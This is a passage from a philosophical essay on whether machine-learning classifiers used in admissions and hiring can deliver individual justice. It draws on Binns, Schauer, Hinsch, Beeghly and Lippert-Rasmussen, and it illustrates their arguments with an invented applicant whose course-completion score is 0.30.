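# Individual Justice and Machine Learning in Admissions, Hiring and Other Selection Decisions

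## How a classifier selects people, and what individual justice asks

Individual justice is the demand that decision-makers judge each person on the particulars of their own case, not by generalising from other people. The idea comes from legal philosophy, where it mostly concerned judges and officials. It is now also applied to machine learning, which universities, employers and public bodies use to help make selection decisions, which give a scarce place, job or grant to some applicants and refuse others. The program that sorts applicants, called a classifier, learns from past cases to put new ones into classes such as "likely to succeed" and "unlikely to succeed". It assesses each new applicant using only the facts recorded in their application and the record of what happened to earlier people who resembled them. Some philosophers conclude that no classifier can do individual justice.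 Others reply that human selectors generalise too, or that treating people properly never required anyone to avoid generalising.

Some automated decisions don't raise the problem in this form. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), a critique of using machine learning to predict what individuals will do, distinguishes such prediction from software that applies a rule someone has already written, as in the allocation of welfare benefits. Software that checks a claimant's income against a legal limit needs only those two figures, whereas a classifier's developers must first derive its rule from other people's records.

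### From past cases to a yes or no

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how developers build a classifier. The developers start with people from past cases whose features (recorded facts such as an exam grade or years of experience) and outcomes (such as whether the person finished a course) are known. They run a learning algorithm on these examples to produce a function that computes a score from a set of features, usually between 0 and 1. A cut-off then turns the score into a yes or a no.

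In an invented example, Ana applies to a college's training course. The college has records of 1,000 past trainees. Fifty of them gave the same answers on the application form as Ana, and 15 of those 50 finished the course. Her score is therefore 15 divided by 50, or 0.30. The college admits people who score above 0.50, so it rejects her.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a classifier in its ideal form a "statistical lookup table". For each combination of features, the table lists how often people with that combination had good outcomes. The 50 trainees are Ana's reference class, the set of people whose record the college uses to estimate her chances. Estimating her chances from their record is an actuarial inference, which insurers also make when they price a policy based on the claims of similar customers.

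The 0.50 needs a separate explanation, because it does not come out of the records. Suppose the college refuses everyone with Ana's answers. Going by the past 50, it makes 15 mistakes, all of them people who would have finished. If it admits everyone with her answers it makes 35. Refusal produces fewer errors, and the same holds for any group whose score is below one half, which is why one half is the right cut-off for a college that minds both kinds of mistake equally. A college that does not mind them equally should put the line elsewhere. Write r for the score, a for the cost of admitting someone who drops out and b for the cost of refusing someone who would have finished. Admitting carries an expected cost of (1 − r) × a and refusing an expected cost of r × b, so admission is the cheaper choice whenever

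r > a / (a + b).

With a equal to b, the right-hand side is 0.50. If the college decides that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wasted place, the cut-off falls to 0.25 and Ana gets in. Her answers and score are the same, but the college has changed its view of which error matters more, and it could not have derived that view from any amount of data about trainees. Often the number of places determines the cut-off instead. The college ranks applicants by score and admits from the top until the course is full, so whether a person with a score of 0.30 gets in depends on who else applied that year.

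Ana is also an easy case, because she has 50 exact matches. A form with ten yes-or-no questions allows 1,024 different sets of answers, roughly one for each past trainee. A form with twenty allows more than a million, so most applicants would match nobody. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and that learning from examples works by approximating frequencies that no one has enough data to count. A working classifier does this by using data on people who resemble the applicant only in part, for instance by giving each answer a weight and adding up the weights. Real systems therefore generalise further than the lookup table does.

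Ana's score of 0.30 means that, if future applicants resemble past ones, 30 of every 100 people the college refuses with the same answers would have finished the course. Ana may be one of the 30, and the score would be no less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same point about reoffending: if seven in ten people with a certain score go on to reoffend, a prediction of 0.7 can be accurate even though a particular person with that score does not. The college will not find out whether Ana would have finished, because she never takes the course.

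The "if" in that sentence also matters, because the people and the institution can change after the frequencies are recorded. If the college hires better tutors or rewrites the final exam, 15 in 50 describes a course that no longer exists. Ana could fairly complain about that, but better statistics would answer her complaint. Even if the number were accurate, she could still object on grounds of individual justice that it comes from 50 other people.

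### Two maxims from Aristotle

Aristotle raises an early form of this complaint in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that all law is universal, but that about some things "it is not possible to make a correct universal statement". Lawgivers still have to speak generally, so they settle for what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When the general wording fits a case badly, Aristotle wants the judge to correct the law by deciding as the lawgiver would have decided with that case in view. He calls this equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

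*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) brought this passage into the debate about machine learning. Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, calls it "Aristotle's other maxim" and derives from it the notion of individual justice, that decision-makers should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about groups they belong to. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has called the same notion "particularised justice", and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Binns also finds it in a US Supreme Court opinion, *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), which appeals to "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses". The opinion is weaker support than it seems, because the case concerned a Hawaiian election open only to voters of a certain ancestry, and an objection to sorting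 voters by descent need not extend to sorting trainees by their answers on a form.

The modern demand also goes further than Aristotle did. He accepted general rules, and says that the law is no less correct for stating what usually holds, because the fault lies in the variety of human affairs. For him, equity corrects the rule in unusual cases. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) finds a stricter notion behind many calls for human oversight of algorithms. It requires judging each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A college could satisfy Aristotle by keeping its classifier and appointing someone to overrule it when an applicant's circumstances were clearly unusual. Under the stricter notion, Ana's 0.30 should not have counted at all, whether or not her circumstances were unusual.

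The strict notion is one reading of a broader moral requirement, usually described as treating someone as an individual. People can accept that requirement without accepting the strict reading. For example, Eidelson (2013) holds in *Treating People as Individuals* that treating someone as an individual does not mean giving up inductive generalisation.

Aristotle's better-known maxim, that like cases should be treated alike, favors the opposite approach. Earlier in Book 5, he says quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He says everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

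That disagreement is the maxim's weak point. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, written for a 2018 symposium on legal precedent, Schauer calls the maxim almost completely empty without a test of likeness, since any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. He argues that a court following precedent deems two cases alike rather than finding them alike, and deliberately ignores differences, some of them relevant, for the sake of stability and predictability. He also gives the example of a pass/fail course, in which a brilliant student and one who barely passed receive the same grade.

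A classifier does this kind of deeming on a large scale. One of Ana's 50 predecessors may have dropped out to nurse a parent, another from boredom, and a third may have finished only because a friend lent her the bus fare. The form had no question about any of it, so for the college's purposes they are the same case, and Ana is the same case again. Anyone who sends in those answers gets 0.30. Binns notes that such models generally return identical outputs for identical inputs, at least until their developers retrain them on new data, and few admissions tutors could promise as much late on a Friday. By the maxim of like cases, then, the college has a good defence, provided it can also defend its choice of questions. By the other maxim the very same feature of the system is the offence. (Computer scientists have turned the like-cases idea into a technical requirement, "individual fairness",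 under which applicants who are similar for the task receive similar outcomes. The name invites confusion with individual justice, and Binns's point is that a system can have the first without the second.)

Philosophers distinguish between comparative and non-comparative justice. Justice is comparative when what one person is due depends on what others can claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, the size of John's slice of a pie depends on how many people have a claim to the pie. Justice is non-comparative when facts about the person alone determine what they are due, as when somebody has already promised John the whole pie.

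Treating like cases alike is comparative. Individual justice looks non-comparative, since Ana's grievance does not depend on how the college treated anyone else, but German legal writing shows that the grievance can also take a comparative form. *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit versus Generalisierung* (Britz 2008) studies the constitutional limits on statistical discrimination, which is treating people differently by one characteristic because it goes, or seems to go, with another. It starts from a rule that grounds commercial pilots at 65, using age as a proxy for failing health. A perfectly fit pilot of 66 loses the job along with the unfit ones. Britz argues that this pilot is wronged in comparison with an equally fit colleague of 60 who keeps flying, and she calls the wrong *Generalisierungsunrecht*, the injustice of generalisation.

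In the college example, under Britz's version, Ana has a complaint only if she is one of the 30 in 100 who would have finished. She can then point to an admitted applicant who was no more likely to finish than she was, and ask why that applicant got in and she didn't. Under the strict version, all 100 have a complaint, including the 70 who would have dropped out, because the college judged them all by other people's records. A reader who doubts that those 70 suffered an injustice does not fully accept the strict version.

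### Three questions

Arguments about classifiers and individual justice tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether a classifier can meet the demand for individual justice at all. Binns argues that it cannot. The question is largely conceptual, because the answer depends on what generalising is and whether past records can be used without it. Formal results are also relevant, since mathematicians can ask whether data could ever determine a probability for a single person. Accuracy figures don't help answer the question, because even a classifier that was right about 99 applicants in 100 would have reached each decision by generalising from other people.

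Whether human selectors meet the demand any better is a separate, more empirical question. Researchers can give the same files to experienced people and to a formula, then compare their predictions with what happened. According to a law-journal review of Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he holds that a formula applied to the relevant factors does better than an individual determination at forecasting reoffending, among other things. He adds that, historically, equity itself proved arbitrary and unpredictable and drifted back towards rules. If he is right, the case for human discretion is weaker, but that does not fully settle whether human selectors meet the demand. A tutor could predict well by silently matching Ana to students from earlier years, and a tutor who read her application for what was in it could still predict badly. Researchers therefore also need evidence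 about how selectors reach their decisions.

Whether individual justice should govern selection at all is a moral question. Measurement can't settle it, but observing systems already in use can show what is at stake: what happened to the people they refused, and whether anyone could explain or correct a refusal. Schauer is sceptical here too. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Profiling, Good and Bad*, that generalisation is the "stock in trade of the insurance industry", and most people accept it there. The comparison has some force, but a driver in a risky group can usually still drive by paying more, while Ana gets nothing.

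The answers also constrain one another. If neither classifiers nor human selectors can do individual justice, the demand for it would give a college no reason to have a tutor rather than a classifier select its students. Anyone who still preferred the tutor would need a different reason.

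## Can any classifier deliver individual justice?

Binns reached his conclusion about classifiers while arguing about something else. Researchers in fair machine learning had treated individual fairness, their technical version of treating like cases alike, as a rival to measures that compare groups. His reply was that everyone who gives the same answers on a form also makes up a group, however small, and that a classifier judges each new member by the earlier ones. The argument takes up only a few sentences of his 2020 paper. Step by step, it goes like this:

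1. A trained classifier gives the same outcome to everyone who has the same recorded features.
2. It gives them that outcome because they are like earlier people who had those features.
3. Individual justice requires decision-makers to assess each case on its own. They must disregard what they have inferred from similar cases in the past, and may need to take in new kinds of information and reasoning that belong to this case.
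4. A classifier therefore fails to do individual justice, however many features it uses.

Under the last clause, collecting more facts does not solve the problem. Suppose the college adds a question about working hours and finds that 10 of the 50 trainees with Ana's other answers worked nights, as she does, and that six of those 10 finished. Her score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and the college admits her, but the new score still comes from ten other people. Even if the college kept adding questions until nobody in its files matched her exactly, it would still be relying on people who resembled her in part.

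Step 1 matters less than it seems to. Binns (2017) observed in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that if discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, then any model that returns the same output for the same attributes would be "quintessentially discriminatory". But identical outcomes are not unjust in themselves, since two tutors could study two applicants separately and carefully and reach the same verdict on both. The college could also make step 1 false by adding a small random number to every score, and no applicant would be any better off. The complaint about other people's records comes from step 2. Step 1 adds that nothing outside the recorded answers can change the result.

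Binns shows that classifiers are incompatible with individual justice, but he does not conclude that colleges must give them up. He calls individual justice "deeply impractical" for anyone who wants to replace human decision-makers with algorithms. He also calls it a logical extension of the argument that generalising by group is wrong. When an employer rejects a woman because of statistics about women, someone may object that the employer was wrong to generalise. That objection applies equally to Ana, whose group consists of people who ticked the same boxes. Anyone who finds Ana's rejection acceptable needs another explanation of what the employer did wrong.

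### A ban on generalising, and an objection to fixed inputs

Step 3 makes two demands, and Ana can base a separate complaint on each.

One interpretation of individual justice bans generalising from other people. The college refuses Ana because 35 of the 50 past trainees who gave the same answers dropped out. Under this ban, the refusal is unjust even if the college kept careful records, chose sensible questions and got the arithmetic right. The ban would also forbid the college from admitting her with a score of 0.80 if 40 of the 50 had finished, because that decision would still rest on other people's results. Few applicants would complain about being admitted this way, which suggests that some of the anger at a statistical refusal is simply anger at being refused.

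The other demand is that the facts that can count not be limited in advance. Computer scientists use the term "decision problem" for a yes-or-no question that a procedure can answer from a fixed range of input values. Binns argues that anyone who really cares about individualised assessment cannot treat selection mainly as a decision problem. A particular case may depend on a fact outside the range. Suppose Ana's employer has agreed to take her off night shifts from September, and night shifts are the reason most of the 35 dropped out. The form has no question about future shifts, and if she wrote the news in the margin, nobody would enter it into the system.

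Sometimes the form contains the relevant facts about an applicant, but the classifier has no way to reason about them. Suppose the form asks whether applicants have ever left a course early, and when. Ana left one in March 2024 because the training company went bankrupt that month and sent all its students home. She answers "yes" and gives the date. Too few past trainees left a course that month for the learning algorithm to find a pattern in the date, so her "yes" counts against her as much as it would if she had left out of boredom. A tutor who remembers the bankruptcy would see from the date that Ana didn't drop out. The objection to fixed inputs applies here too, because the college decided in advance which facts could count, and the training records determined how they would count.

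Either complaint can apply without the other. Software that checks a claimant's income against a legal limit doesn't generalise from earlier claimants, so the ban doesn't cover it. But its inputs are fixed, and a claimant whose income jumped for one month because of a late payment has no way to get that considered. An experienced tutor who lets applicants say whatever they like can hear about the bankruptcy and the shifts, but she also generalises from twenty years of former students.

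### Why Binns reserves individual justice for people

In the 2022 article on human oversight of algorithms, Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination, which people also want from a decision.

A college is consistent if it gives two applicants with the same file the same result. Suppose a tutor telephones Ana, learns that her employer has moved her to day shifts, and admits her. Ben gave identical answers and his employer has also moved him to day shifts, but nobody telephones him and he is rejected. The call gave Ana something closer to individual justice, but it made the college inconsistent.

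Fairness between groups can also conflict with individual justice. An example in the 2020 paper shows this, though Binns uses it for a different purpose. An admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, the American admissions test, so it treats a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from anyone else. The adjustment may well be fair to the group, but it relies on an average. An applicant who lost 200 points to adversity gets the same 100-point adjustment as one who lost none. Both could say that the panel had used one generalisation to correct another.

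The 2022 article argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. Binns had already described in 2020 how a person in the loop might look into facts about the individual that the algorithm does not consider, and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways the algorithm could not. This is a good answer to the objection to fixed inputs, but it does not show that the person avoids generalising. A tutor who hears about Ana's shifts still has to decide what they mean for her chances, and presumably does so from experience of other students. Individual justice, read strictly, forbids that too, so considering more facts is not enough for the tutor to deliver it.

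Binns also raises two difficulties for his own position. It is unclear how individual justice can fit with the other values when people and software share a decision. And if people apply their judgment to only some cases, individual justice is itself unequally distributed. A college might receive 600 applications and have time to read only 60. If it reads those with scores near the cut-off, nobody reads Ana's, because her score of 0.30 is too low. The college has then used a generalisation to decide who receives individual justice, and the other 540 applicants get no benefit from human review.

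This kind of loss is also easy to miss. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat argues in *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases* (2023) that turning people into cases makes comparative justice easier to see than non-comparative justice. The college's records, for example, are a spreadsheet with one row per applicant and the same columns for everybody. An auditor can sort it to find two identical rows with different results, or work out whether women get in less often than men. Sorting will not reveal that Ana's row leaves out the bankruptcy, because there is no column for it and the other rows leave out such things too. Kiviat's point helps explain why researchers have many measures of fairness between applicants and none of whether an applicant got what she was due. But it does not establish that Ana was due anything more. A sceptic could accept Kiviat's point and say that non-comparative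 claims are hard to see in a spreadsheet because they have little substance.

### The tutor generalises too

The best-known reply to the ban on generalising is that nobody obeys it. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Schauer calls generalisations "an unavoidable feature of our decision-making existence". A traveller assumes that flying from Boston to New York is quicker than taking the train. A shopper trusts a make of car because it has been reliable in the past. People do not have time to investigate each case, so they go by what usually happens.

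Schauer rejects generalisations that have no statistical support, which he calls spurious. He is mainly interested in those that have support but are not true of everyone, such as that bulldogs tend to have worse hips than other dogs, or that teenagers are worse drivers than the driving population as a whole. Such a generalisation can be well supported and still be false of nearly every member of the group. According to figures in Harvard Magazine, pit bulls made up 1 per cent of American dogs and accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. That makes a pit bull roughly 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, yet almost all pit bulls have never killed anyone. The college's generalisation about Ana is strong by that standard, since it would be right about 70 people in 100.

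Schauer also argues that assessments people think of as individualised are often generalisations themselves, which is the part of his reply most relevant to human selectors. Binns set out the argument in 2017, three years before he used individual justice against classifiers. An employer rejects a smoker after reading that smokers are, on average, less hard-working. The smoker objects that nobody assessed him individually, so the employer drops the rule and gives every applicant a test that predicts productivity better. The employer still has to generalise from how people with certain test scores have worked to how this applicant will work, although those people are a smaller and more informative group than smokers. Unless the test is perfect, some people who do badly on it would have been good at the job.

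An interviewer has the applicant in front of her, but she still needs evidence about other people to judge what the applicant's answers predict. Suppose the tutor asks Ana how she will fit the course around her job, and marks her up for answering confidently. Ana's confidence is a reason to expect her to finish only if confident people finish more often than hesitant ones. Any grounds the tutor has for thinking so come from earlier candidates, whether she interviewed them herself or picked up the idea from colleagues. She may not realize that she is drawing on them. If she has a dozen former students in mind, half of them misremembered, she is making the same kind of inference as the classifier, but from worse records than the 50 it has on file.

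Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives this inference a general form. He defines a profile as a conditional probability:

p(Gᵢ | Fᵢ) = α

Here i is a person, F is a set of characteristics that others can observe, G is a trait or future behaviour that they cannot yet observe, and α is how likely G is given F. For Ana and the classifier, F is her answers on the form, G is finishing the course and α is 0.30. For Ana and the tutor, F includes her manner in the interview and α is something like "pretty good". Hinsch notes that α need not be a number, so the definition covers the tutor even without a calculation. He describes this way of forming expectations as a universal cognitive strategy that people apply to everything, including moral character. For example, they call someone a fair judge because her past fair judgments lead them to expect more.

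Hinsch's later article, *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), adds a case that should worry anyone who supports the ban on behalf of people who suffer discrimination. Women who have met discrimination from employers can reasonably expect more of it, Hinsch says. But the next employer could complain that they were judging him by other employers. A rule against all generalising would protect him, as well as the women, from being judged this way.

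Philosophers writing about stereotyping make a similar point. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and expects a stranger in an official-looking uniform to help. The child has judged the stranger by apparent membership of a group. If judging people that way were wrong in itself, the child would have done something wrong, which Beeghly thinks is plainly false. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen recognised the problem in *We Are All Different* (2011), and rejected the view that treating people as individuals means doing without statistics. His own definition, which Beeghly quotes, requires a decision-maker to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". On that definition, a tutor who ignored Ana's 0.30 without any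 reason to think it misleading would fail to treat her as an individual.

Binns's logical extension is that if the employer wronged the woman by generalising, then colleges also wrong applicants like Ana. Schauer and Beeghly would answer that generalising is often harmless, so it cannot by itself be what wronged the woman, and Ana's case needs its own argument. Both inferences are valid. Which one to accept depends on whether a person is more certain that generalising is what wronged the woman or that the child in the grocery store is innocent, and most people will be more certain about the child.

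Hinsch locates the wrong of discrimination in the burdens that a whole practice of selection imposes. If only one employer in town refused to hire women, he argues, that employer would be behaving badly, but women could find work elsewhere and would not suffer the special burdens of discrimination. When most employers refuse, a woman keeps meeting the same refusal. By this test, Ana has a serious grievance if every college within reach uses much the same classifier, and a slighter one if only this college does. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't address Ana's complaint, which was about how the first college judged her, before she had applied anywhere else.

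### What a defender of the ban can still say

Some selectors don't predict anything, so the claim that every selector generalises is too strong. Beeghly mentions delis that give customers numbered tickets, as an example of fairness requiring people to be numbers for a while. The assistant serves whoever has the next ticket, regardless of how earlier customers with that number behaved. A college could fill its course in order of application, by lottery, or by awarding places as prizes for an exam that applicants have already taken. None of these methods relies on what became of other people, so the ban is at least possible to obey.

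Obeying it has serious drawbacks, however. A queue or a lottery ignores other people's records, but it also ignores Ana's own qualities, which individual justice requires the college to assess. A prize does recognise something she has done. But a college that wants its students to finish would have to either set that aim aside when choosing them or assume that people who do well in the exam tend to finish. That assumption is the generalisation Schauer found in the employer's test.

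Sometimes a decision-maker can avoid prediction by waiting. In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told staff not to serve the rowdy young people who had been gathering there, and staff took this to cover anyone who looked queer. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets in protest. Beeghly takes the society to be asking Dewey's to refuse service only to people whose actual behaviour warranted it. The staff could easily have done that by serving everyone and throwing out whoever caused trouble. A college with 30 places can't admit everyone and see who drops out. It could offer more than 30 people a trial fortnight and judge them on that. It would learn something about Ana herself, but it would still have to predict from two good weeks how she would do for the rest of the year.

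A more promising answer begins from an ambiguity in Hinsch's examples. Someone who expects fair judgments from a judge with a fair record is reasoning from that judge's past to the same judge's future. In Hinsch's later article, someone who expects dogs to attack because dogs have attacked him before is reasoning from some individuals to others. Hinsch treats both as profiling. Individual justice forbids only generalising from other people, so its defender can allow the first kind of inference and forbid the second. For example, if Ana has finished two evening courses while working nights, the college can judge her by that record because it is her own.

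But nobody can use Ana's record to predict what she will do without also relying on a generalisation about how consistently people behave. A tutor knows that finishing two courses makes finishing a third more likely, while winning the lottery twice doesn't raise the chance of a third win, because she knows how people and lotteries generally behave.

A defender can concede that and adopt a weaker rule, that a selector may use other people's records to interpret the facts about Ana but not to replace them. This rule is much easier to believe than the original ban, and it fits the sense that the employer who knows only that an applicant is a woman has hardly looked at her. But a classifier can satisfy it too. If developers use only features that record what applicants themselves have done, such as courses finished and attendance, every fact in a score is about that applicant, and the earlier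 cases supply only the weights. The tutor also gets her weights from earlier cases. A defender who wants to accept the tutor and reject that classifier has to find some other difference between them.

Understanding might be one, because the tutor can explain why moving off nights would help Ana finish, while a classifier may be relying on a mere correlation. Hinsch warns against making too much of this, because a good predictor need not cause what it predicts. He cites irregular eye movements, which predict schizophrenia extremely well although, by his account, they are neither a cause nor a symptomatic effect of it. But the example shows only that such predictions can be accurate, and an applicant might accept that a college's prediction was accurate and still resent losing a place over something that had no effect on how she would do. Hinsch acknowledges this worry in his 2026 article,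 where he calls it one about substantive relevance. A rule that required causally relevant features would exclude some classifiers and some interviewers' hunches, but not all of either, so it would not support the conclusion that every classifier fails.

The law gives the ban some support, though less than it may appear to. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to accept statistical generalisations about groups as a defence of otherwise illegal discrimination. She adds that courts, lawyers and scholars largely ignore or even embrace practices that break this principle, such as diagnostic algorithms that take account of race and make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. The principle is demanding, but it applies only where the discrimination is "otherwise illegal", as it is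 with race. It does not rule out generalising about people who have changed jobs three times or left a course early.

Perhaps the idea should not take the form of a ban. Beeghly quotes the philosopher Lawrence Blum, who holds that failing to see someone as an individual is "a bad of all stereotyping". Something can be bad whenever it happens and still be worth doing. On this view, the child in the grocery store does something trivially bad but not wrong overall, while a college that turns Ana away because of 35 strangers does something worse. Beeghly keeps the complaint but gives it a more limited role in explaining wrongful stereotyping. According to a review of *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Schauer traces the preference for judging particular cases to a character in Plato's *Statesman*, who admits that nobody can fit a general rule to every person but thinks it a disgrace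 not to do so where possible.

If generalising is a drawback, a college has to weigh it against the drawbacks of not generalising. Schauer also argues that testing every driver over 80, or every 15-year-old who wants a drink, would be prohibitively expensive, so the law uses ages. He defends uniformity too, and suggests that the US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which set prison terms by a formula, may prevent mistakes precisely because they limit what judges can do. These are reasonable points, and their weight varies a great deal between selectors. A company with 60,000 applicants can't talk to all of them, but a college with 60 applicants for 30 places can, so "we had to generalise" would be a poor excuse for the college not reading Ana's application.

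Only weaker versions of the ban on generalising are therefore defensible. A college may have reason to prefer facts about Ana's own conduct, to insist on causally relevant features, or to regret having relied on strangers' records. None of these versions separates all classifiers from all human selectors.

### The objection to fixed inputs survives

Schauer's reply doesn't address Ana's other complaint. Even if the tutor constantly generalises, she can still listen when Ana tells her about the bankruptcy and change her mind, whereas the classifier will keep returning 0.30 until somebody changes an input.

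Hinsch's 2026 article strengthens this complaint. He imagines an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving her career for family reasons, but whom employers hesitate to promote because more women than men do leave. He sees the problem less in the logic of probabilistic reasoning than in the information the employer uses. The woman also belongs to groups defined by her age, education, biography and professional record, and an estimate that uses too little of this information is unreliable and to some extent unfair.

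An invented example shows how much difference the extra information can make. A company has had 100 women and 100 men as managers. Fifty of the women and ten of the men asked at some point to work part-time. Of those who asked, 40 per cent left within five years, compared with 10 per cent of those who didn't, and these rates were the same for women and men. So 25 of the 100 women left (20 who had asked and 5 who hadn't) and 13 of the 100 men (4 and 9). An employer who looks only at sex will think a woman nearly twice as likely to leave. An employer who also looks at requests for part-time work will estimate a 10 per cent chance of leaving for a woman who never asked, the same as for a man who never asked.

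Hinsch is more pessimistic about his own example. He says the woman's sex would still count against her statistically as long as women leave early in greater numbers, even if every other feature counted in her favour. This does not follow, as the figures above show. Her sex counts against her only if women leave more often than men who are like them in every other recorded respect. Sometimes they do, and then more data will not help her, but in other cases the group difference disappears once the employer knows something more directly related to leaving.

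But adding features is not the same as leaving the list open. Imagine that one of the 50 women asked for part-time hours for six weeks because she had broken her ankle. The company's improved classifier puts her with the people who have a 40 per cent chance of leaving. It could add a question about the reason for the request, and the next manager with a broken ankle would benefit. There would then be another manager whose reason was not among the options. The company finds out what its form left out by getting somebody wrong, and the correction usually comes too late for that person. (Language models, which can read a whole letter, have no form of this kind and so raise the question afresh.)

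The tutor generalises too. When she hears that Ana is coming off night shifts, she reasons that people who have slept are better at attending classes, which she learned from other people. Her advantage over the classifier is that she can use knowledge that was never in the training records, and can decide while Ana is talking which of the many things she knows applies. The objection to fixed inputs is a demand for that ability, which a selector can have while generalising constantly.

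A tutor who can take anything into account can be swayed by Ana's accent or a shared enthusiasm for tennis. She may also hear a good explanation from Ana and never ask Ben for his, which is the conflict with consistency that Binns raises. To prevent this, a college might reasonably use a fixed set of inputs. It would then accept that some applicants will lose a place because the form misrepresents something about them, in order to reduce the risk that others lose one because of a tutor's prejudice.

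Some institutions use a fixed list for only part of a decision. *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* gives the example of the US Internal Revenue Service, which uses a statistical score to sort through millions of tax returns for signs of dishonest filing, such as unusually large deductions by doctors and lawyers. A taxpayer with a high score can expect an audit, in which an auditor looks at that person's own receipts and the taxpayer has a chance to explain. Ana had no such chance, because the college treated her 0.30 as the decision.

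Human selectors can have the same defect. If the college replaced its classifier with a tutor using a scoring sheet, which took two points off for leaving an earlier course and told her to consider nothing else, Ana would lose the same two points because of the bankruptcy. Even if the tutor knew what had happened, she could not take it into account.

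## Accounts of treating people as individuals that permit some statistics

The ban on generalising failed because it ruled out too much, including a lost child looking for someone in uniform. Philosophers who give up the ban still have to explain what an employer does wrong in rejecting a woman because of statistics about women, and whether the college wronged Ana in the same way. Several have proposed conditions for treating someone as an individual that a decision-maker can meet while using statistics. Beeghly tests such conditions by whether they pick out the right cases and whether they explain why those cases are wrong. She applies both tests to the ambitious thesis that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat someone as an individual. Even if a condition is too weak to support that thesis, a college could still use it to work out what it owes Ana.

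### Using all the relevant information

According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a decision-maker treats someone as an individual if and only if they use all the relevant information reasonably available. This condition avoids Beeghly's problem of absurdity, because the lost child knows nothing about the stranger except the uniform, and so has used all the information she had.

On this condition, the college should consider the bankruptcy as well as Ana's score of 0.30, because she gave the date on the form and a quick search would turn up the rest. Her move to day shifts is harder to discover, since the college would have to phone her. At ten minutes a call, a college with 60 applicants needs 10 hours to call everyone, and a college with 600 needs 100 hours. If the small college refuses Ana without calling, it has probably failed to treat her as an individual, but the large college may not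 have, even if it refuses her on the same form and score.

Whether information is reasonably available also depends on who the decision-maker is. Beeghly imagines an employee at Dewey's, the lunch counter that turned away anyone who looked queer, sizing up a teenager he has never seen before. He could chat to the boy and find out whether he is a troublemaker, but he might lose his job for it, so the information may not be reasonably available to him. An admissions clerk with orders only to type in the forms could say the same about the bankruptcy, but the college that gave the orders could not. Lippert-Rasmussen's condition therefore does little to constrain institutions unless it applies to the institution as a whole.

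Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, points out that much also depends on what counts as "relevant". Suppose an applicant belongs to a group with below-average productivity, but her last employer kept promoting her. Scholes thinks the fact about the group then seems irrelevant. That is often but not always true, because group membership becomes irrelevant only if people with the same promotion record do equally well whichever group they come from, and an employer would need data to know that.

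Beeghly has two objections to this definition. In her first case, a man on a bus passes the protest outside Dewey's and silently thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He grew up in a sect that kept outside information from its members, and he can't get off the bus to talk to anyone. The more sheltered his life has been, the stronger the case that he has used all the information reasonably available to him, and so has treated the protesters as individuals. Beeghly finds that conclusion unbelievable. In her second case, Fatima forms a view of a cup in her cupboard without using all the information she could easily get. By the definition, she fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she does nothing wrong. The definition can't explain why the same carelessness would matter if she were judging a person.

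Lippert-Rasmussen can answer the example of the man on the bus because he doesn't hold the thesis that Beeghly is testing. As she notes, he explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does, and doesn't think that failing to treat people as individuals is inherently wrong. He can say that the man used all the information he had but wronged the protesters in some other way. He would have some trouble explaining that wrong by the harm it did, though, because the man kept the thought to himself.

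The cup is a harder case. Beeghly suggests adding a reason from outside the definition, such as that respect for persons requires us to take care in judging them. Such a reason is easy to find in Ana's case, because a place on the course matters to her. But the same reason would apply to a bank that mislaid her savings by not reading its own records, and nobody would accuse the bank of failing to see her as an individual. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote a similar complaint from Eidelson, who says that Lippert-Rasmussen turns a worry about "a very particular way of misrelating to another person" into a general demand to be careful with evidence.

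### Giving weight to a person's own choices

Eidelson's alternative begins with an ambiguity in the phrase "treating people as individuals." In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson (2020) describes how the footballer David James praised his manager, Harry Redknapp, for treating everyone as an individual. James meant that Redknapp made decisions about training case by case and made them well. Eidelson calls this the thin sense of the phrase. A town can treat dogs as individuals in this sense by testing each dog for safety instead of banning whole breeds. If the town bans a breed instead, the owner of a harmless dog of that breed can fairly complain that the ban is inaccurate, but the town has not demeaned the dog.

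Treating people as individuals also has a thick sense, which concerns respect. Eidelson's examples include advertisements on Washington buses in which a driver says that he is also a husband, a father and a Navy veteran, and hopes that riders will see "all the things I am". He wants riders to recognise something about him, not to select more carefully, since they don't select drivers.

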